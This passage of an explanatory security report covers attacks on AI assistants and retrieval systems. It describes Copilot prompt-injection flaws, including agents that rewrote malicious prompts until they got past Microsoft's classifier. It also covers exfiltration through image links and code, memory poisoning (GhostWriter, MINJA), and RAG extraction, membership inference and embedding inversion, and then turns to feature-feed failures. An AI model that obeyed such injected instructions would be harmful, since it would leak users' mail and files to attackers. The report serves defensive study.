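| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Link, or a web page for Copilot to summarise | Click, or ask for the summary | Messages to the attacker's server |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Email | Make an ordinary request | Image address, generated file or program code |

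Researchers at the security company Varonis found the three flaws that involved links, and Microsoft has fixed all three. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that Copilot's protection against leaks covered only the first request, so the attackers told Copilot to do everything twice. Reprompt did not affect business users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but SearchLeak did, and SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* lists the victim's mailbox and stored files among the data at risk.

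ReLeak most closely resembles EchoLeak, and the same team, now at Cato AI Labs, found both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the team used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts until some passed Microsoft's classifier. Data could then leave by three routes. Copilot could put it in an image address that Bing fetched, or in a link inside a Word or PDF file that Microsoft's background software opened. It could also run code that sent the data directly, although Microsoft had designed the code environment to have no outside connection.

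Microsoft learned of the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August and patched them between 17 September and 15 November, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Cato knew of no affected customers. Cato sells security products, so it has an interest in a pessimistic assessment, but its complaint that too little had changed since EchoLeak fits the record. Microsoft had closed the old routes for leaking data, but new features such as file generation and code execution opened others.

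### Instructions that outlast the conversation

Injected text in a prompt normally loses its effect when the conversation ends. The effect can last much longer if the assistant has a memory, a small knowledge base that the assistant writes itself. Consumer assistants save facts about users and their preferences. Some agents save past tasks with the reasoning they used, and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for the next task. Greshake and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an attack could persist by copying itself into this kind of memory.

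TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that CoSnitch, a flaw in Copilot, let a web page plant instructions in a user's permanent Copilot memory when Copilot summarised the page. The instructions would survive a password change because the attacker did not rely on access to the account.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that poisons an assistant's memory by email. In one example, the attacker sends an email falsely saying that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, and weeks later, when the user asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four language models, the attacker's content entered memory in about 98% of attempts and affected a later task in about 60%.

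The changed address is both a false fact and a hidden instruction. An assistant that never obeyed commands in emails could still save and use the address, because remembering new addresses is part of its job. If an assistant can take actions, a false fact may be enough to redirect them.

### How reliable is memory poisoning?

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most-cited measurements, which come from an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that shares one memory across all its users. For example, an attacker who wants a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data asks normal questions about A and adds a claim that A's records are now under B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and saves the exchange to memory. The attacker then asks again several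 times, shortening the added claim each time, while the agent copies the reasoning from its earlier answers. Eventually the memory holds an innocent-looking question about A with reasoning that leads to B, and the agent retrieves it when a doctor asks something similar.

Later papers usually quote MINJA's results as over 95% for injection and over 70% for attack success. The current version of the paper gives averages of 98.2% and 76.8%, but attack success varies widely between settings.

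| Agent and model | Subject of the attack | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, GPT-4 | Patients | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, GPT-4 | Medications | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Web shopping, GPT-4 | Products | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Web shopping, GPT-4o | Products | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | Terms in exam questions | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | Terms in exam questions | 100% | 68.9% |

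Only three of the six settings exceed 70%. Injection success measures how many of the attacker's own questions produced the false reasoning, while attack success measures how many of a victim's later questions did. Injection success is easier to achieve because the attacker writes his questions to match the records he has just planted.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that these tests were too favourable to the attacker because the memories held few legitimate records. They repeated the attack on a medical agent, first with an empty memory and then with six correct records, two of which concerned the targeted patient. Attack success fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to 0% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. With Llama, nearly all the injections into memory still succeeded, but the model followed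 the correct records.

This test is a useful warning about the headline figures, but it is narrow. It used one pair of patients and one target question, and the attacker planted two records per attempt, compared with up to 15 in most of Dong and colleagues' settings. Planting four made no significant difference. The agent also ranked memories by how few characters separated them from the question, whereas most agents compare embeddings. This ranking favoured correct records that mentioned only the right patient.

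Dong and colleagues also tested agents with non-empty memories, mixing the attacker's questions with 30 to 50 from other users. None of those users' questions concerned the patient or product under attack, so the planted records had no direct competition. When they raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, attack success on patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% in the medication and GPT-4o shopping tests. Correct records seem to protect an agent when they resemble the victim's question closely enough to displace the planted ones, much as correct passages do against a planted document.

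MINJA's success also depends on how the system stores memories. *MemPoison* (2026) finds the attack less effective when a language model summarises or filters each exchange before saving it, because the summary may lose the reasoning that the attack needs. But the paper also presents a new attack designed to survive this step. Giving each user a separate memory blocks the simplest version of MINJA, although an attacker could still take over an account. Separate memories offer little protection against GhostWriter, because it arrives in the user's own email.

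Companies are already trying to influence AI assistants' memories for profit. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts for this purpose from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and law. Many were attached to buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and some of the prompts probably came from ready-made tools marketed as a way to get websites into "AI memory".

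These prompts arrived through a click, not through retrieval. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants saved the instruction or changed a recommendation, and it says the effect varied between assistants and over time. The study shows that people outside research laboratories consider memory worth manipulating. It also identifies a risk the companies may not have intended, which is that an assistant that learns to trust a website may extend that trust to comments strangers post there.

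### Detecting instructions and training models to ignore them

A detector scans incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injected instruction. EchoLeak and ReLeak both got past the detector Microsoft used. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Dong and colleagues' tests show how a detector can be too narrow or too broad. They first gave GPT-4o a description of the trick used against the medical agent and asked it to flag malicious questions. It caught 261 of 270 attacks on that agent but none of the 225 on the shopping and question-answering agents. When asked more generally to flag anything risky, it caught 82 of those 225 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions in the patient test, which would make the medical agent almost unusable.

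Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In the medication test, the general detector caught about 90% of attacks and flagged 6% of harmless questions. If 10 of 10,000 questions were malicious, a detector with these rates would catch about 9 of them and flag about 600 harmless ones.

Developers can also train a model to ignore commands in documents by rewarding it for treating them as information, or they can mark outside text so that the model can recognise it. David C reports that marking makes attacks harder, and that even simple tags can help. But a model cannot ignore every instruction in a document. If a customer asks the support assistant how to descale a kettle, the answer is a list of instructions in the manual. The model has to judge whose purpose an instruction serves, and an attacker can write text that makes this difficult.

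Tests with a fixed set of attacks are a poor guide to how well such defences withstand an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs attacks against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, including filters and specially trained models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found success rates near zero for the majority. An attacker with fewer attempts or less knowledge would do worse, so these defences may still stop casual attacks. However, the ReLeak team's automated search suggests that repeated attempts against a commercial product are affordable.

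### Limiting what can happen after reading

Ordinary software can restrict what a wrong instruction achieves, even if there is always a chance that the model will follow it. David C recommends a rule, taken from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, Copilot could summarise a stranger's email but could not search the company's files while the email was in its prompt, so EchoLeak would have failed even if the model had followed every instruction.

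Keeping outside and internal text apart makes the assistant less useful. An employee may want to compare a supplier's email with an internal contract, which requires both in one prompt. Reddy and Gujral recommend the separation but accept that Copilot might then overlook relevant information.

Willison (2025) offers a looser test, called the "lethal trifecta". A system is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. In a company assistant, the easiest to remove is often the way to send data out, for example by not loading images from outside addresses. But developers must find every such route, and the three in ReLeak included one that Microsoft believed it had closed. Access permissions on documents reduce the private data within reach.

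A more elaborate design keeps untrusted text out of the planning. David C cites 2025 work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major examples. In their design, one model writes the steps using only the user's request, so an instruction injected into a document cannot add a step. A second model, without access to tools, reads the documents and extracts values such as a date or an address. Ordinary software carries out the steps, tracks where each value came from and checks the value against security rules before acting.

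Retrieved text can still change a value within a planned step. If the user asks the assistant to email a colleague and a planted message supplies the address, the assistant follows the correct plan but emails the wrong person. The security rules must catch this case, for example by requiring the user's approval for any address that came from outside. That check works only if the system keeps a record of where the address came from. If the assistant's memory saves the address without its source, the check will fail when the address is used weeks later, so provenance labels would have to stay with the data when it is stored and retrieved.

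Torres and colleagues propose a defence that applies rules to what an agent may save to memory and screens each entry again when the agent retrieves it. They report that it greatly reduced GhostWriter's success while the agent remained useful. Users of assistants with a visible memory can also inspect and delete entries, as Microsoft advises, but to catch a planted preference they would have to recognise that they never expressed it.

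The appliance maker could apply the same approach to refunds. The assistant may propose a refund after reading forum posts, but a conventional program checks the order, limits the amount to the purchase price and pays only the card the customer used. An injected instruction could then at worst cause an improper refund to a real customer. David C adds that attackers usually need several tries, so the company should log and investigate refused actions. If the company could not tolerate the remaining risk, he would advise against using a language model for the task.

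## What can leak out of a retrieval system?

An outsider may be able to get confidential text out of the support assistant just by asking a question, whereas poisoning it or injecting an instruction requires a way to put text in front of the model. Information can leave a RAG system by four routes, and each needs a different kind of access.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the attacker learns |
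|---|---|---|
| Lost permissions | An ordinary account, or none if the assistant is public | Documents the user could not open at their source |
| Extraction | The ability to ask many questions | The content of stored passages |
| Membership inference | A copy of a document and the ability to ask a few questions | Whether the knowledge base contains that document |
| Embedding inversion | Stored embeddings and, usually, access to the model that made them | An approximation of the original text |

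### Permissions that stay behind

The appliance maker's staff keep their notes in help-desk software that customers cannot open. One note says that staff may accept returns for up to 60 days if a customer threatens to complain publicly. The indexing program uses an account that can read every note. It copies the text into the knowledge base, but it copies the list of people who may read each note only if someone has programmed it to. A customer who is not trying to attack the system asks about returning a blender after 45 days. The note is highly relevant to her question, so the retriever returns it and the assistant tells her about the exception.

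To prevent this, the retriever should search only documents the user is allowed to read. If $D_{t,u}$ is the set of documents that user $u$ may read at time $t$, the retriever should compute $R(q, D_{t,u})$ instead of $R(q, D_t)$.

This check has to happen when the question is asked because permissions change. If a manager restricts a note on Tuesday, an index that relies on Monday's access lists will keep returning it. The check should also come before ranking. Suppose the retriever ranks everything and returns five passages, and the software then removes four because they are staff notes. The assistant is left with one passage, and the returns policy, which ranked sixth, never reaches the prompt. If the retriever searches only permitted passages, it returns the five best ones the customer may read.

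Once a note is in the prompt, ordinary software can no longer reliably keep its content out of the answer. The company could instruct the model not to reveal staff notes, but the model might still use the note to work out its reply. If the customer asks whether 45 days is too late and the assistant answers "not necessarily", it reveals the exception without quoting the note. An instruction injected through a forum post could also override the company's. Keeping the note out of the prompt prevents the model from disclosing it.

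Filtering for each user takes work and adds delay, since every passage needs a current access list and every search needs an extra check. A compromise is to store a label such as "public" or "support staff" with each passage, filter by label first, then check the few remaining passages against the help-desk software. The user's identity must come from the login system, because a user could falsely claim to be a manager in a typed message. Filtering does not stop an attack like EchoLeak, which used an employee's own access rights.

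There is little research on this problem. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, found far more work on removing personal details from documents than on keeping documents from unauthorised insiders. Eight of the papers proposed access control, but it scored only 0.17 on the review's maturity scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on published code, tests on several datasets and attention to running costs. The review also found very few tests on live systems, so there is no good estimate of how often permissions fail in practice.

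Correct permissions do not help if a document contains something it shouldn't, such as a customer's address pasted into a public troubleshooting guide. Bodea and colleagues call inadequate removal of personal data a major point of failure. Software can detect and mask such details before indexing, but this may make retrieval and answers worse.

### Caches and shared indexes

An assistant may keep a cache of earlier answers to avoid generating them again. Some caches match questions that are worded differently but have similar embeddings. Suppose an employee asks for the longest possible returns period, and the assistant correctly answers from the staff note. If a customer later asks nearly the same question, the cache returns the employee's answer. The permission filter never runs because the assistant doesn't search.

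Bodea and colleagues warn that stored answers and prompts can reach other users in this way, though they report no experiment that measures it. The company can prevent it by reusing an answer only for people who are allowed to read all the documents behind it, but this makes the cache less useful. If 1,000 people ask the same question, the system generates one answer with a shared cache, 20 with separate caches for 20 permission groups, and 1,000 with a separate cache for each person.

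Indexes shared between companies carry a similar risk. A supplier that runs assistants for many companies may keep all their documents in one index and label each passage with its owner. If a programmer forgets the owner filter in one search function, the appliance maker's assistant could retrieve a competitor's price list. A separate index for each company prevents this leak, but the supplier must then run and update many indexes.

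### Extraction by repeated questions

The appliance maker may not want a competitor to copy its entire collection of repair guides, but this can happen even when permissions are correct. Each customer is allowed to read any guide, so someone who asks enough questions could collect them all. If the permission filter is missing, the same method works on confidential notes.

An extraction question usually combines words that steer the retriever towards some area of the knowledge base with an instruction for the model to repeat the text it has received. The attacker saves the answer, moves to another area and asks again. The main difficulty is that similar questions retrieve the same passages.

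Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six such attacks under the same conditions. Their four knowledge bases held medical consultations, emails from the energy company Enron, text from Harry Potter and encyclopedia entries about Pokémon. They measured how well an attack explores a knowledge base by dividing the number of different passages retrieved by the total number retrieved, including repeats. The table gives averages over the four knowledge bases, with no defence and with a threshold that discards passages not similar enough to the question.

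| Attack | How it chooses the next question | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomText | A language model writes a random sentence | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| RandomToken | It joins random word fragments | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| IKEA | It asks ordinary questions, favouring subjects that worked before | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| CopyBreak | It alternates new subjects with text that might precede or follow what it has extracted | 26.5% | 22.4% |
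| RandomEmb | It imitates the embeddings of random Wikipedia text | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | It aims for embeddings far from the passages already obtained | 60.9% | 24.0% |

These percentages are the number of different passages as a share of all passages retrieved, not of the knowledge base. If an attacker asks 200 questions that each retrieve five passages, 60.9% means 609 different passages. That would be nearly half of the 1,300 Pokémon entries but only about 0.1% of the 517,000 Enron emails. A small company's private collection is therefore easier to copy than a large archive. The measure may also explain why IKEA appears to improve under the threshold, since discarding repeated passages raises the percentage even if the attacker gains nothing.

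DGEA's lead depends on knowing which embedding model the retriever uses. When Qi and colleagues gave the attacker a different model, DGEA's performance fell sharply. IKEA and CopyBreak, which use natural language, did about as well either way.

After the system retrieves a passage, the attacker must still get the model to disclose it. In a test on Vietnamese medical questions and answers, RandomToken's command to repeat the text produced answers that overlapped completely with the retrieved passages, while the overlap was only 2% for IKEA, which gives no such command. IKEA gets paraphrases instead, which are less useful for copying a novel but may be enough for learning about the 60-day exception.

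The defences worked best against explicit requests. A language model that screened incoming questions blocked most attacks, and instructing the answering model not to reveal private information reduced leaks from explicit commands. Neither worked against IKEA, whose questions look like ordinary ones. Telling the model to summarise cut RandomToken's word overlap in the Vietnamese test from 100% to 4%, but a short summary can still contain the secret. A similarity threshold of 0.5 or more stopped attackers from retrieving nearly anything, but it also excluded many passages that legitimate users needed.

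Qi and colleagues also tested SAGE, a defence that rewrites the whole knowledge base so that the original wording can't be copied. It protected the data better than summaries or secrecy instructions did, but they estimate that rewriting the Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. A company would also have to rewrite each new or changed document.

Retrieval can reduce leaks of a model's own training data. Language models memorise some of their training text, and attackers can sometimes make them repeat it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues reported in *The Good and the Bad* (2024) that a model given retrieved passages disclosed less of its training data. This matters to a company choosing between training a model on its confidential documents and retrieving from them. Retrieval exposes the documents to the attacks described here, but the company can delete a document or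 hide it from particular users, which is much harder once a model has been trained on it.

### Testing whether a document is there

Membership inference is a test of whether a particular document is in a system's knowledge base. The result can be sensitive even when the person running the test already has the document. For example, if a journalist with a leaked memo about a dangerous fault in a blender's motor can show that the memo is in the support assistant's knowledge base, she learns that the company knew about the fault. The test can do similar harm with a patient's record or a confidential contract.

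Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, developed a membership test called MEntA that needs only a copy of the document and the assistant's ordinary answers. A language model first writes a summary of the document and five questions about its beginning, middle and end. The attacker puts the summary in front of each question to help the retriever find the document. A second model then checks whether any sentence in the assistant's answer follows from the document. The score is

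$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - u_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $h_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ contains a supported sentence, and $u_i$ is 1 if the assistant says it does not know. Four supported answers and one "I don't know" give a score of 0.6. A score above a chosen threshold suggests that the document is present.

Checking whether an answer follows from the document works better than comparing their wording. If a record says that patients took 500 mg twice a day and the assistant says the daily dose was 1 g, the record supports the answer even though they share few words. General remarks on the same subject, however, can resemble the document without depending on it.

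Nguyen and colleagues tested 1,000 documents that were in the knowledge base and 1,000 that were not, for each of three scientific and medical collections. With Microsoft's Phi-4 as the answering model, a document in the knowledge base scored higher than an absent one 89% to 99% of the time. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of absent documents, the test identified 71% to 91% of those present. Results were weaker with the other three models, and the lowest identification rate at that threshold was 31%.

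An older attack based on yes-or-no questions did much worse, but it used only five questions per document in the comparison instead of its usual 30 or so. MEntA's attacker also needs a few documents known to be present or absent to choose a good threshold. The test is better for checking one suspected document than for searching a long list of mostly absent ones, where false alarms accumulate as they do for detectors of injected instructions.

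These questions are difficult to detect because they resemble normal research. GPT-4 recognised only about 6% of them as attacks. A detector that looks for unusual similarity to a single document caught more, but in its worst case it also flagged 88% of harmless questions.

### Turning embeddings back into text

Some companies keep embeddings after deleting the original text, on the assumption that a list of numbers reveals nothing. Embedding inversion attacks try to reconstruct the text. They matter mainly where embeddings are stored or sent on their own, since a thief who copies a complete vector database usually gets the passages too. (Embeddings can also be a hiding place for stolen data, as in the VectorSmuggle technique, but inversion recovers what they already contain.)

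Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied vec2text, an inversion method from 2023, to newer commercial embedding models. They assume an attacker who has stolen some embeddings, knows which model made them and can run that model on her own texts. She embeds millions of public passages and trains one model to guess a text from its embedding. A second model compares the embedding of the guess with the stolen one and revises the text, up to five times in this experiment. Training the attack models for all three embedding models took roughly 770 GPU hours, which a modestly funded attacker could afford.

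The test used 800 short English texts in each of five categories. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. It recovered 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. The figures for Mistral's model, in the same order, were 31.6%, 18.5%, 9.9% and 7.0%.

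The health figure comes from texts of 60 to 80 characters, about a sentence, while a stored passage often runs to hundreds of words, so it does not mean that a thief could reconstruct half of a hospital's records. Many of the prompts also followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which a model might have guessed without the embedding, and Elaasar and Lopes did not test for this. They also did not measure whether the attack recovered names and numbers, which are often the sensitive part. However, more rounds of correction might have raised the rates. The 2023 study recovered 92% of 32-token texts in its strongest setting.

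Keeping the embedding model private makes inversion harder but may not prevent it. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), existing methods need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. The recent Zero2Text method needs no leaked pairs or training, but it must query the victim's embedding model. Mu and colleagues describe another method designed for attackers who cannot query the target model.

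Disguising embeddings in a simple way may not protect them. One proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each embedding to length 1. If the secret number is 7, the embedding (0.6, 0.8) becomes (4.2, 5.6), which has length 7, and dividing by 7 restores the original. Adding random noise is a more common defence, but noise that hides the text also disturbs the similarities on which retrieval depends.

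Ordinary encryption protects a stolen disk or backup with little overhead. It doesn't protect against someone who controls the running system, because the search software must decrypt the embeddings to compare them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, could remove the need to decrypt them, but *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) reports that encrypted retrieval still has significant scaling problems. Encryption also doesn't prevent extraction or membership inference, because the attacker reads the same decrypted answers as any other user.

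### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits how much any single document can affect an answer. A randomised system $M$ satisfies it if, for any two knowledge bases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one document and any set of answers $E$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. If both are zero, each answer is as likely with the document as without it, so the answers reveal nothing about the document, but the system cannot use it either. At $\varepsilon = 1$, adding or removing a document can make an answer at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is almost 3,000.

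The definition also limits membership inference. If a test wrongly flags 1% of absent documents and $\delta$ is negligible, it can correctly identify at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times 1% of those present. That is about 2.7% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 20% at $\varepsilon = 3$. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the guarantee would allow a test that identifies more than 99% of the documents present.

*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that meets the definition. It retrieves 80 documents and has the model write a separate answer from each. It then counts how many answers contain each word and adds random noise to the selection of the most common ones. If the gap between the selected words and the rest is large enough, the model receives those words with the question and writes the final answer. Otherwise, the model answers without retrieved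 information.

Private retrieval improved answers only slightly when the privacy guarantee was strong (small $\varepsilon$). On 100 questions from Natural Questions, a small Llama model scored 21.67 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers without documents. With the private system, it scored 22.55 at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 25.18 at $\varepsilon = 8$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the system generally did no better than the models without retrieval. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model did nearly as well at $\varepsilon = 3$ as with ordinary retrieval. The system generated 80 draft answers and a final one for each question, and most correct answers were only one to four tokens long.

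Tang and colleagues prove their guarantee for a single answer, but an attacker can ask more than once. In the simplest accounting, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so five answers at $\varepsilon = 1$ together provide only the protection of $\varepsilon = 5$. The operator must therefore limit the number of questions, add more noise to each answer or accept a weaker guarantee. The guarantee also covers each document rather than each person, so a customer who appears in ten staff notes has much weaker protection than one who appears in a single note.

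For the appliance maker, the deeper problem is topics that only one document covers, such as returns of refurbished blenders. A system that hides the influence of every single document will usually hide answers on those topics too. Differential privacy suits questions whose answers many documents share, such as which faults customers report most often. The company doesn't need it for a returns policy that everyone may read. For a confidential staff note, the permission filter is cheaper and keeps the text out of the prompt altogether.

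## How do live feature feeds fail, and how can they be manipulated?

On 18 November 2025, a faulty data file used by a machine-learning model stopped most of the traffic through Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors. Nobody had attacked the company, and the model had not changed. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day, making the outage one of the best-documented failures of a live feature feed.

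### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare's Bot Management product gives each request to a website a bot score, an estimate of whether a person or a program sent it. Customers use the score in rules, for example to block likely bots. The model that calculates the score reads its features from a file. Bots change their behaviour quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network.

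A program builds the file by querying a database for the names and types of a table's columns. The database keeps the underlying data in a second area, which the query had never returned results from until that day. At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a permissions change that made the second area visible. The query did not specify which area to search, so it began to return duplicate columns, and each duplicate became an extra feature in the file.

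The proxy, the software that handles web traffic, reserves memory for at most 200 features. About 60 were in use, but the duplicates took the number past the limit. Cloudflare was running two versions of the proxy at the time. The newer one checked the number of features but had no code to handle a file that failed the check, so it crashed. Visitors saw an error page instead of the website they wanted.

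| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Errors begin (Cloudflare's text and timeline differ) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two internal services around the newer proxy |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new feature files |
| 14:30 | They send out a correct file, and most traffic recovers |
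| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The errors came and went at first because the permission change reached the database's machines gradually. The query produced a bad file only if it ran on a machine that already had the new permissions, so the network failed and recovered as bad and good files replaced each other. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from a network-monitoring business owned by Cisco, describes how the same test might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Once every machine had the new permissions, every new file was bad and the errors became constant.

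Internal errors rarely behave like this, so the engineers suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page also went down. It runs entirely on other companies' equipment, so some of the team concluded that an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's own systems. The team also knew of a recent series of very large attacks by Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices that floods its targets with traffic. Until 13:05, engineers investigated errors in an internal storage service and tried measures such as limiting accounts. It took them about two hours from the first errors to identify the feature file as the cause.

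The effects spread well beyond bot detection. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page used another Cloudflare service that had failed. ThousandEyes lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected. Some organisations directed visitors straight to their own servers, which restored their websites but removed Cloudflare's protection. Martin Greenfield, who runs a monitoring company, argues in Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019* that automation which sends out a configuration instantly also "scales failure".

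The bad file listed many features more than once, though each entry could have been correct on its own. Checking the values one by one would have missed this, but rejecting duplicates or limiting the file's length before distribution would have caught it. Cloudflare promised to treat files from its own systems as cautiously as files from users, and later redesigned how it releases such changes.

### Loud failure and silent wrong output

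The older proxy kept running when it received the same file, but it wrongly gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of human visitors, while websites that did not use the score were unaffected.

The newer proxy produced errors that an automated test could count. The older proxy failed silently. It still delivered pages and returned a number in the usual place, so a monitor that checked only for errors would have shown a healthy system. Visible errors reduce availability, while silent failures compromise integrity, and which is worse depends on who uses the output. At 13:05, Cloudflare's engineers moved two internal services to an earlier version of the proxy, where the same fault had a smaller impact.

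A default value can also make a system too strict or too lenient. A bot score of zero made people look like bots, so the affected websites would have received complaints. The fraud scorer introduced earlier refuses payments that score above 0.9, so if a fault gave every payment a score of zero, the company would approve them all. Customers would have no reason to complain until they found strange payments on their statements.

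Cloudflare's email security service had a milder silent failure during the outage. It temporarily lost access to a source of IP address reputation data and became less accurate at detecting spam, but it still delivered email. Cloudflare reported no critical effect on customers.

### Stale, mis-scaled and missing values

The fraud scorer could receive wrong features for much more ordinary reasons than a network-wide crash. Suppose the program that updates each card's hourly payment count stops at 14:00. A thief steals a card with a count of 1 and makes 30 payments by 14:20, but the scorer still receives the stale count of 1 and may miss the fraud. Another customer made 12 payments before 14:00 while shopping for a wedding. Her count stays at 12 all afternoon, so the company may refuse her next payment at 17:00.

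A change of units can do similar damage without producing an impossible value. Two payments made 1,000 km and half an hour apart imply a travel speed of 2,000 km/h, which strongly suggests that two people are using the card. If another team rewrites the location software to report metres per second, the model receives 556 and treats it as 556 km/h. That is slower than an airliner, so the warning disappears. A check that the speed is positive and below 5,000 would accept both numbers.

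Rescaling creates a less obvious version of this problem. Developers often convert a raw value $x$ into a number of standard deviations from the average:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If payments in the training data averaged €50 with a standard deviation of €60, a €200 payment has a $z$ of 2.5, which is unusual. But if the live software recalculates the average and standard deviation from each batch, $z$ also depends on the other payments in the batch. In a batch from an electronics sale, with an average of €150 and a standard deviation of €100, the same payment has a $z$ of only 0.5. Google's course on production machine learning systems warns about this and suggests calculating both figures once from the whole dataset and keeping them constant.

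Missing values are dangerous when software replaces them with zero. If the feature store takes too long to respond and the code substitutes 0 for the hourly count, a card with 25 payments in the past hour looks unused. In this scorer, zero is the lowest-risk value a card can have. A separate marker for missing data would distinguish a missing count from a true zero, if the developers had also trained the model on examples with the marker.

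### When training and live use disagree

Developers usually write two programs to calculate features, one that processes stored history to train the model and another that processes live events. If the two programs calculate a feature differently, the live values mean something different from the values the model learned from. Engineers call this training-serving skew.

Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the bank Nubank, attributes much of the mismatch between training and live features to miscommunication, because the people who train a model are usually not the ones who put it into service. One of his examples is a feature that counts purchases over 30 days in training but over only 15 days in use. In another, the data scientist wanted the number of transfers in the last 24 hours, but the engineer counted transfers since midnight.

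The same misunderstanding could affect the fraud scorer's hourly count. If a thief makes 30 payments between 13:20 and 14:00 and four more by 14:05, the training program would count 34 payments in the last 60 minutes at 14:05. A live program that counts from the start of the clock hour would count 4. The two counts would agree at 14:59 and differ most just after each hour begins. A test run late in the hour could therefore miss the mistake, and a thief who noticed the pattern could exploit it.

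Skew can also appear long after a successful launch. Almeida says most of these cases occur because another team changes a service that supplies the data. He thinks a company can't control all these changes without slowing its teams down, so it has to monitor the results. The scorer saves the features it used for each payment, the training program later recalculates them, and a third program compares the two sets. The share of exact matches shows how common mismatches are, and the differences measure their size. In his example, a feature is wrong in about 10% of cases on one day and 40% on another, but the errors are much larger on the first day. He thinks occasional bad values are inevitable and mostly harmless, especially in models built from decision trees.

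Google's engineering rules, as reproduced in *Training-Serving Skew*, recommend saving the feature values used in live scoring and training later models on them. According to the rules, skew has reduced the performance of Google's production systems. Saving the values keeps training consistent with live scoring, but it doesn't make the values accurate. If the hourly count is stale when the scorer reads it, the company will train its next model on the stale count, and comparing the training and live values won't reveal the error because they match.

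### Shaping a fraud counter from outside

A feature can mislead even when it is fresh, correctly scaled and consistent with training, because the person it describes may have chosen its value. A company that refuses a card after more than five payments in an hour will miss a thief who makes five payments an hour on each of 20 stolen cards. All 100 payments are real, and every count is accurate. Also counting payments at each shop's terminal would catch the thief if the payments all went through one shop, so the thief would have to spread them over several.

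A thief can also raise an average gradually. Suppose the company refuses any payment above five times the card's monthly average, and a card has made 30 payments averaging €20, so the limit is €100. A thief who makes five payments of €90 raises the average to €30 and the limit to €150. But this takes time, so the cardholder may notice, and the thief needs a rough idea of the card's payment history.

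Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, make this lack of knowledge part of their model of an attacker. They divide the inputs to a fraud detector into three groups:

$$x = \langle x_c,\, x_k,\, x_u \rangle$$

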